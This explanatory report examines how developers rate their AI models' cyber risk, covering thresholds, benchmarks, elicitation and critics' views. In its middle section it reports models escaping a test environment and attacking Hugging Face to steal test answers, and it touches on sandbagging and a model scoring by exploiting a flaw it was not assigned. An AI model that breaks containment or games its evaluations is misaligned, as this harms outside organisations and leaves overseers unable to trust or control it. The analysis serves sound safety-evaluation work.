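# How far developers' own cyber risk ratings of AI models can be trusted

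## What a cyber risk rating is and how a developer assigns one

A cyber risk rating is the level, such as High or Critical, that an AI developer gives its own model for the cyber harm the model could enable or cause. The developer writes the scale, runs or commissions the tests, and announces the result. OpenAI published the first version of its scale in December 2023. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in September it gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra.

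The rating matters because OpenAI has attached duties to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the scale and covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use it, or checking who they are. It must also protect the model against intruders and insiders, and guard against harmful actions by the model itself before staff use it on a large scale. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and the 2025 text includes an instruction to "halt further development" until the company has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

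OpenAI first had to act on that instruction in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, while others met the new requirements and could run. Whether this partial halt satisfied the company's own rule depends on whether the controls OpenAI wrote that month count as the missing Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but the rewriting was still in progress on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

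The rating caused only part of the delay. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring also required roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models themselves used.

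A model's rating affects which customers can use it. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised attack testing, could use it. OpenAI checks those customers' identity and eligibility and requires two-factor login and a list of approved internet addresses, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026). Infobae also reported that on one set of exploit tasks, Astra with its filters on refused everything, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

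If a rating is too low, the developer releases a dangerous tool with light safeguards. If it is too high, people who defend computer systems lose the use of the tool or face constant interruptions. OpenAI expected Astra's extra checks to disrupt some legitimate work in this way.

### The two thresholds

The definitions use terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, and an exploit is a working method, usually code, for taking advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. Once someone discloses the flaw, it becomes an N-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. A hardened target is a system with up-to-date defences switched on, such as a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who breaks into it cannot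 reach the rest of the machine. Security teams grade the severity of a vulnerability by how much an attacker could do with it.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is whatever keeps attackers from doing more than they do already, such as a shortage of skilled people. The framework gives two ways in which a model could remove one:

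- It automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". End-to-end means the whole attack, from the first way in to the final effect.
- It automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which are flaws that a real attacker would have a use for.

OpenAI associates its High rating with the danger that familiar kinds of attacks will become cheaper and more frequent, and that the balance between attackers and defenders will shift.

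A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With tools attached, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must manage this "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". Functional means that the exploit works, which is more than making a program crash.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies only "a high level desired goal". The person names an outcome and the model works out the plan. OpenAI's examples of novelty are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, the channel through which an attacker steers machines already taken over.

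At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned about a kind of threat with "no ready precedent", in which a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems or into OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

The ratings depend heavily on words that OpenAI's framework does not define. It gives no number for "many" and does not list the defences that make a target "hardened". It also does not explain how a hardened target differs from the "reasonably hardened" one in the High definition, although this distinction is part of what separates the two levels.

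OpenAI's restatements make the boundary between High and Critical even less clear. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a High model as one that can build "working zero-day remote exploits" for systems with good defences, or give real help with sophisticated, hard-to-detect break-ins at businesses or industrial plants. By that wording, a model that can develop zero-day exploits against defended systems already qualifies as High, and Critical adds mainly breadth and independence from people. In September 2026, OpenAI also paraphrased the Critical threshold, using "without a person guiding each step" where the formal definition has "without human intervention". A model that needed a human hint twice a day could meet the paraphrase but not the formal definition. Anyone judging a rating therefore has to decide first which wording the evidence should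 meet.

### From threshold to rating

A threshold describes what a model could do to real systems. A developer cannot test most of that directly without attacking those systems, so OpenAI uses substitutes for direct tests, and people make a decision at each stage.

The work starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm with the AI model and how. OpenAI's staff write it with advice from outside experts, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's abilities and risks, lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether the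 model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that the attack would take. It considers both well-resourced and smaller groups, as well as the possibility that the model begins a harmful action no user requested.

Staff then choose or build proxy tests, which measure something that should go along with the dangerous ability. The oldest common type is capture the flag (CTF). The organisers prepare a target with a weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful intruder can read it. Recovering the flag proves the break-in, so a computer can mark the attempts and a developer can run hundreds of them with little effort. However, the organisers built the target to be breakable. Exploit benchmarks are closer to practice because they use real N-days, often dozens or hundreds, and the model must produce a working exploit for each.

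A cyber range is a simulated network. The attacker has to get into one machine, find passwords or other credentials there, move to the next machine, and repeat this until it reaches the goal. One failed step can end the attempt, so a range tests planning and persistence in a way a single puzzle cannot. How closely it resembles a real company's network depends on whether its builders included working alarms and people who respond to them.

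None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the means they already had. An uplift study measures it by giving the same task to people with the model and people without it. A model can score well on work that any competent attacker could already do from public guides, in which case the uplift is small. OpenAI applies the same idea when choosing which risks to track, and includes a risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning out of reach with the tools and resources available in, for example, 2021.

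OpenAI decides which tests count, and it changes them. For Astra, it used four public benchmarks and two of its own. It retired the CTF set and another benchmark it had used to assess High capability, because models scored so high on both that the results no longer showed a difference between them.

OpenAI is supposed to set an indicative threshold for each of its automated tests in advance, meaning a score at which a model may have reached the capability in question. The biology chapter of the Astra system card shows how it does this. Twelve scientists with doctorates took a test on faults in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. For several newer biology tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts and conceded that setting a threshold was difficult. The text of the cybersecurity chapter describes the automated tests and compares Astra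 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no threshold for any of them. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved but not what score should count as the threshold, so the cyber rating depends more on judgement.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI tells its testers to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. They should use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. If OpenAI intends to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers may also have to train it further on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better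 elicitation methods. If a model sandbags, meaning that it performs below its ability in a test, testers must either overcome this or assume a conservative upper estimate of its ability. OpenAI itself decides when its testers have tried hard enough.

Experts help check whether the automated scores mean what they appear to mean, through what OpenAI calls deep dives. These can include red-teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries, as well as consultations and evaluations by outside bodies. The framework does not require an outside evaluation for every model. OpenAI arranges one if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". For Astra, OpenAI's own specialists supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system, and Irregular, a security company, ran separate tests.

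The automated results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. Under the framework, it uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, rather than a formula. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

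The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. It can decide without the group's participation. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. Everyone with a formal say in the rating works for OpenAI or sits on its board, though outsiders can supply evidence and opinions.

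### "Meets", "treats as" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI can mean different things when it assigns a level to a model. If it says that a model *meets* a threshold, it is claiming that the model has the ability described there. If it *treats* a model *as* High, it has chosen the safeguards for that level, which it can do while unsure whether the model has the ability. If it says that it *cannot rule out* a level, it means that the tests so far do not show that the model falls short.

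The framework allows for this kind of caution, since OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In December 2025 OpenAI went further and announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model launched in February 2026, was the first to be treated this way at launch. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed that Astra "meets" the threshold. Much of the practical effect came with the earlier, weaker statement, because the pauses and stricter controls began in August.

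OpenAI uses these words loosely. It wrote in the system card for the GPT-5.6 family that it was "treating" the three models as High. On 7 August it wrote that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and "assessed" it at the High threshold, which sounds like a finding.

| Model | Cyber rating | Basis or wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Treated as High, as a precaution | February 2026 |
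| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | "Treating" as High; Sol later "assessed" at High | By August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | Rating as CNA reported it | Before November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August, "meets" on 1 September | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Rating as CNA reported it | 5 November 2026 |

A rating that says a model meets a threshold is easier to prove wrong than a precautionary one. If OpenAI says that Astra meets the Critical threshold and Astra cannot do what the threshold describes, the rating is false. A precautionary High rating may still have been sensible given the evidence at the time, even if the model turns out to be weaker than feared. A series of precautionary ratings is therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of the tests behind them.

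All the ratings in the table are on OpenAI's scale, and they do not carry over to other companies' models. Another developer's "High" would have that developer's own definition, even though developers borrow from one another. OpenAI notes in its framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel a policy of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and that a framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook, partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Even a rating from OpenAI needs the name of its scale, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate set of risk tiers for cyber offence.

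One provision would require OpenAI to apply its thresholds to another developer's model. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's assessment of a competitor's model could therefore lead it to loosen the safeguards on its own models.

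### Three questions about validity

Validity is how well a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A test can run correctly and still have little validity for a particular rating.

A test may not measure the ability named in the threshold. ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks OpenAI ran on Astra, gives the model a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine along with the code that fixed it. The Critical definition concerns flaws that nobody has reported, so a model could get full marks on ExploitBench and still be poor at finding new flaws. Its score might also partly reflect memory if the training data included test problems or their solutions, which is known as contamination.

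If a threshold describes a real ability, different kinds of tests for it should give similar results. The tests of Astra did not fully agree. OpenAI's specialists reported a working attack on a hardened browser, while Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened", used different targets, or given the model different amounts of time. Until someone establishes why the results differ, neither can be substituted for the other.

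One way to check a rating is to compare the test results with events outside the test. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla's classification is an outside check on how serious the flaws were, but it doesn't show how much of the work the researchers did themselves, and whether the model meets the Critical definition depends on that. Records of real attacks could provide a stronger check, but they are difficult to interpret. If OpenAI rates a model correctly and then restricts it well, the attacks that would have confirmed the rating may never happen, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a rating that was too high.

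## Four views on how far the ratings can be trusted

People who have examined the same evidence hold four views of developers' ratings. Some consider the ratings sound and, if anything, cautious. Others think they are too low or come too late. A third group thinks they exaggerate the danger, and a fourth argues that nobody outside the company can tell which way a rating errs.

Much of the argument began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. OpenAI's High and Critical levels do not apply to Anthropic's models, so skeptics were judging Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous and its decision to withhold it. Most of their arguments also apply to OpenAI's ratings, because both companies tested their own models and chose what to publish.

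### The ratings are sound and lean towards caution

If anyone has an accurate figure for a model's cyber ability, it is probably the developer, who can test a version that customers never get, with the refusals turned off and a large computing budget. An outsider who uses the public product is testing the safeguards as much as the model. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's later model Mythos 5, because it refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model. A low score in such a test would not show that Mythos 5 itself is weak.

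OpenAI's defenders can also point out that it acted early on Astra. It announced its "cannot rule out" finding after only a few days of results, more than three weeks before it decided that the model met the threshold. If it had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks working under the old controls.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted losses for the sake of caution, and it is hard to see why they would do so if they did not believe their own tests. When OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It also warned customers that its new checks might stop long tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and promised $100 million in usage credits to the organisations that would use it for defence, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new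 model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Outside testing gives this view some support. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model found and exploited zero-days but had "clear limitations against hardened targets". That fits a rating below Critical. But good access makes an accurate rating possible without guaranteeing it, and a policy of acting early doesn't help if the tests miss a dangerous capability.

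### The ratings come too low or too late

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing power can make a capable model fail, and these problems can only lower scores. OpenAI acknowledges this by treating its results as lower bounds, but it has to stop testing at some point and choose a risk level. Attackers can carry on for months, with better tools than the testers had.

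Developers may also replace a model with a better one before researchers can recruit participants, run an experiment and publish it. Projecting from older models is risky too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had jumped far above the previous trend on its index of cyber ability. According to Platformer, Mythos acquired its hacking skill through general improvements, without specialised cyber training. Any upgrade could therefore carry a model over a cyber threshold, even if the developer made it for other reasons.

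The clearest accusation that OpenAI had rated a model too low followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, spoke to three people who thought this looked like Critical capability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading", because the models had worked through a weekend on their own and chained several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI "needs to say much more" about how the threshold works.

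OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level, and Astra, the model it later rated Critical, had no part in the attack.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the threshold's wording. Johnson himself noted that Critical requires zero-days "of all severity levels", which might include flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. Two companies' systems are also hard to describe as "many" critical systems. The incident better fits the other route to Critical, in which a model carries out a novel attack from start to finish given only a high-level goal. But on OpenAI's looser 2025 description of the High level, a High model could have carried out much of this attack.

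OpenAI pointed out that it had reduced the models' cyber refusals for the test. Based on later testing, it also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This bears on whether customers could have done the same thing, but it does not justify the rating, which concerns what a model can do with its safeguards off. OpenAI must also protect a Critical model during internal work, and this attack began inside the company.

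Epoch AI argued that the models' ability should have surprised nobody, since benchmarks and expert assessments had already indicated that leading models without safeguards could carry out such an attack. If so, the tests had detected the ability, and any mistake was in how OpenAI used the results to assign a risk level.

Safeguards can also come late even when the rating is right. In February, safety experts accused OpenAI of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High without the required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson told Nolan that the models in the July attack clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were.

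### The ratings overstate the danger

Usually nobody defends the target during a test by investigating alarms, changing a stolen password or disconnecting a machine. Some tests also remove technical defences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, raised this objection the day after Claude Mythos was announced. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that Mythos had faced a much easier job than a real attacker because sandboxing was off. He regarded the result as a proof of concept and the model as only incrementally better than recent ones.

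In May, Marcus made a broader argument about reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated the length of software tasks that Mythos could complete, measured by the time they would take a person. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that the headline figure required only a 50% success rate, and that the model would look weaker if METR required 80% or 95%. His argument was about software development and applies only partly to hacking. An attacker who can try a hundred companies may accept a success rate far below 50%, but one who must cross a closely watched network without setting off an alarm needs much greater reliability.

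Some security specialists doubt that attackers are short of flaws to exploit. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that finding many problems was not necessarily what mattered most. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said in *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse* that most attacks still do not depend on AI and that ransomware gangs can strike in under an hour. If Kaiser is right, a model that finds new flaws may not remove the kind of bottleneck described in OpenAI's definition of High.

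Cheaper models may also be able to do some of the same work. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes how the AI security researcher Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. All eight found it. Marcus acknowledged that such replications used a simplified set-up, and a flaw is much easier to spot in a short, preselected piece of code than in a whole operating system.

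If the replications hold up, Mythos would be less exceptional, but anyone could download a model with some of its dangerous abilities. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, appears to accept both points. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) quotes him calling the launch "very much a PR play" but also describing AI systems as already "superhumanly good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

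These objections are weaker against Astra. OpenAI's specialists reported that Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox, so Marcus's complaint about Mythos does not apply to that test. In July, OpenAI's earlier models had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, although it detected and contained the intrusion, as sceptics would expect of a defended target. Marcus's claim that Mythos was close to the trend also relied on an index of general ability, whereas Epoch AI's cyber index showed a large jump. The two can both be right if models are improving faster at hacking than at other things.

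Security companies' reactions to Astra also differed in emphasis. In TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, the experts worried that OpenAI had not tested enough and, above all, that people could no longer rely on the model's written reasoning to see what it was doing.

### What a developer gains and loses by a rating

A developer has commercial reasons to avoid rating a model Critical, the highest level. That rating can delay training, limit what the company sells and give competitors time to catch up. After an incident, it can also amount to an admission. If OpenAI had agreed in July that its unreleased model was Critical, it would have had to explain why it had not already halted development, as it had promised to do.

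But a high rating is good publicity. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to treat model releases and their documentation as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors", while allowing that some of the claims may be true. When a company calls a model too dangerous for general release, it also tells buyers that the model is powerful. A security firm that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber to test its clients' defences could see the Critical rating as a recommendation. A high rating also helps the developer defend itself if the model later causes harm, because the developer can say it gave a warning.

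These incentives vary with the level of the rating. OpenAI already plans for every new model to be High, so another High rating probably adds little to its costs. Astra's Critical rating came with weeks of interrupted work, so OpenAI's willingness to bear costs is better evidence for that rating than for the High ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because OpenAI released Astra broadly in September, and the attention may have been worth a few weeks' delay. Outsiders don't have the financial information to judge whether it was.

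### Nobody outside can tell which way the ratings err

A developer may have reasons to rate a model's risk high or low, so outsiders need evidence that does not depend on its motives, but the developer controls most of that evidence. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie (2026) accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but complained that it had shown the public only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes".

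The essay's main example is the false-alarm rate, meaning how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic said that its contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but this does not give the false-alarm rate across everything the model reported. Two models could find the same 200 real flaws, one in a list of 220 suspected flaws and the other in a list of 5,000. If a company published only the confirmed flaws, the two models would look identical, although the second would need a team of experts to sort through its output. The difference matters for a Critical rating, which by definition requires the model to work without human intervention.

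Other critics found further gaps. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she also objected that withholding the model "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, reports that the cybersecurity chapter of the 244-page Mythos system card gives no count of zero-days, and that the claim of "thousands" came from Anthropic's launch announcements.

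Other developers have these problems too. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of the card's main results depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or model configurations unavailable to the public. It called such practices common in the industry and credited Anthropic with disclosing more about model comparisons and contamination than OpenAI and Google. The complaint about selective evidence therefore applies at least as strongly to OpenAI.

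OpenAI published exploit results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers do not have. Testing with that access is a sensible way to measure dangerous ability, but a reader could easily think the results describe the ordinary product. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* warns that differences in test software, safeguards and reasoning settings also make it hard to compare companies' published scores.

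The resulting error could make a rating too high or too low. Schneier and Lie expect models to do best on popular browsers and open-source programs, because these resemble their training data, and worst on medical devices or industrial controls. A rating based on browser tests might then exaggerate the danger to a power station. But the same rating could also be too low, because an attacker who already understands industrial controls could supply the missing knowledge and use the model to find flaws that the developer's engineers would not know how to look for.

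This scepticism has limits. If a developer shares an exploit, another specialist can run it and see whether it takes over the machine, however often the model raises false alarms. Some outsiders have also used Mythos. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, reported fewer false positives, although Cisco was one of Anthropic's launch partners. Such access still leaves open who controls the evidence, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

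### Which views fit together

Someone can trust a developer's intentions and still want outsiders to check its results, as Schneier does. Even a cautious company can choose a poor test or misread the results.

"Too low" and "too high" contradict each other only if they are about the same claim and the same model. OpenAI's tests could underestimate how well a model finds zero-days while its rating overestimates the harm the model would cause, because companies detect many attacks or criminals already have easier methods. The early High ratings could also have been too cautious and the first Critical rating overdue. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* took a middle position, concluding from independent evaluations that the danger was "real, if more bounded than the company has implied".

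It is harder for someone outside the developer to be confident in the ratings while also believing that outsiders cannot know whether the ratings are too high or too low. It is easier to defend the milder view that outsiders may be unable to confirm the exact level but can sometimes rule out a large mistake. After the July attack, for example, it would be difficult to argue that OpenAI's strongest models belonged below High.

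### Five questions of fact

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. What do benchmarks measure? If success against prepared targets carries over to networks with active defenders, the charge of exaggeration loses much of its force. If it does not, even a perfect score may reveal little about the danger to a real company.

2. Do people gain from the model? An impressive model might add little to what skilled attackers can already do, yet allow beginners to attempt attacks that were beyond them.

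3. What is the human yardstick worth? Anthropic said that Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws. The meaning of such a claim depends on which humans the company had in mind, how much time they had, and whether anyone measured their performance or only estimated it.

4. Do tests draw out a model's full ability? If more attempts, better tools or a larger budget keep raising the score, a rating based on the first result may be too low. If the score levels off, a developer has better grounds for saying that the model falls short of a threshold.

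5. What can outsiders establish? They might repeat the developer's tests, run their own on the same version of the model, or see only the results that the developer selects. Their agreement with a rating is worth much less in the last case.

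## What capture-the-flag tests, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges show

Benchmarks supply most of the numbers behind a cyber risk rating. What a number means for a real attack depends on how the testers built the target, how many attempts they allowed and how they judged success.

### How a capture-the-flag task works

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model works in an isolated environment with a short description of the target and some ordinary security tools. It runs commands, using each result to choose the next one, until it submits the right flag or uses up its budget. Testers often set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

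The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty. Apprentice tasks typically need less than a year of experience and expert tasks ten years or more, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI averaged the results over five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens.

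A CTF task leaves out much of what an attacker has to do. The organisers choose a target that can be broken into, whereas a real attacker has to decide which company to attack and may spend weeks on software that has no usable flaw. Nobody defends the target, so the model can send thousands of clumsy requests that would set off alarms on a monitored network. The task also ends when the model reads the flag, but a spy or an extortionist often needs persistence, meaning access that survives a restart or a password change.

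In some ways a real attack is easier than a CTF challenge. A criminal can look for the weakest of a thousand companies, buy a stolen password or trick an employee, while the model has to break one particular program. A CTF score therefore measures one technical skill and could overstate or understate how well the model would do against real companies.

CTF tasks can use real flaws. OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 CTF-style challenges built on software inspired by what OpenAI runs in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra recovered the flag in ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. These results are better evidence of Astra's ability to find unknown flaws than an ordinary CTF score. But the model had the source code and an isolated copy of each target, so the test did not show whether it could enter a company's network unnoticed.

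### How the number of attempts changes a score

Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts. If a tester allows 12 independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the model's chance of passing is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The same model could therefore score 10% in one table and 72% in another.

Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@12 is the share it solves at least once in twelve attempts. Pass@12 is more useful if an attacker can keep trying without consequences, for example on a private copy of the software. Pass@1 better reflects the situation of an intruder whose first mistake would alert the defenders. A score is hard to interpret unless the tester says which measure was used.

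In December 2025, OpenAI announced that CTF performance had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The announcement does not give the number of attempts each model had. If a challenge counted as solved when at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, the 76% could correspond to an average single-attempt success rate anywhere from 11%, if every challenge were equally hard for the model, to 76%, if the model always solved some challenges and never solved the others. By the same reasoning, the 27% could correspond to anything from about 3% to 27%. If both models had the same number of attempts, the later model solved many more challenges within that limit, but the two percentages do not show how often it would have succeeded on the first try.

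OpenAI used both measures when it tested Astra on SRE-Bench, a benchmark in which the model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The model must meet six objectives to solve each challenge. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. If all the challenges were equally hard for Sol, it could reach that score by succeeding in only about 25% of single attempts.

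### Saturation

Before rating Astra, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because models were already scoring close to the maximum on both. CVE-Bench is a collection of web application flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue.

Two models might score 98% and 99% on a saturated test, and a single faulty task could account for the difference. The newer model might be slightly better or far better, but the test has no tasks hard enough to show which. A saturated test can still identify weak models, because they will score badly. So OpenAI's old tests could still support a claim that a model has certain skills associated with High, but they could not help decide whether it had reached Critical.

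New benchmarks can saturate within months. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Many earlier benchmarks stopped at a crash, but crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, so ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 graded steps. The early steps include reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice.

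In May 2026, Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each of a set of flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code, and most could make V8 crash on some of the flaws, but none achieved code execution in the main test. The ninth model, Mythos Preview, achieved it on 18 flaws, typically in two of its three attempts.

By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. A model gets full marks for a flaw only if it achieves code execution, so Astra must have done so in all 41 tasks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI had updated its test infrastructure and combined the results of five attempts, whereas Lee and Brumley used three. Still, in less than four months, ExploitBench had gone from too hard for any public model to too easy for comparing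 Astra with later models.

AISI has a similar problem with its "narrow suite", a set of self-contained tasks that test individual hacking skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges is low. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate its usual measure, the length of task a model can complete reliably. It keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the results understate what the new ones can do.

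### Contamination

OpenAI believes that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of the flaw CVE-2023-6702 and its patch, but Astra failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different published flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to execute code.

ExploitBench's check for code execution confirms that the model's code ran, but not which flaw the model exploited. Astra could therefore get full marks on a task without exploiting the assigned flaw.

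Remembering the right published flaw can be enough for some attacks, because many organisations run software that they have not updated. But recall does not help with the zero-days in the Critical threshold.

OpenAI responded by building a second version of ExploitBench, using only flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Memory of the original 41 flaws cannot explain that lead. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks.

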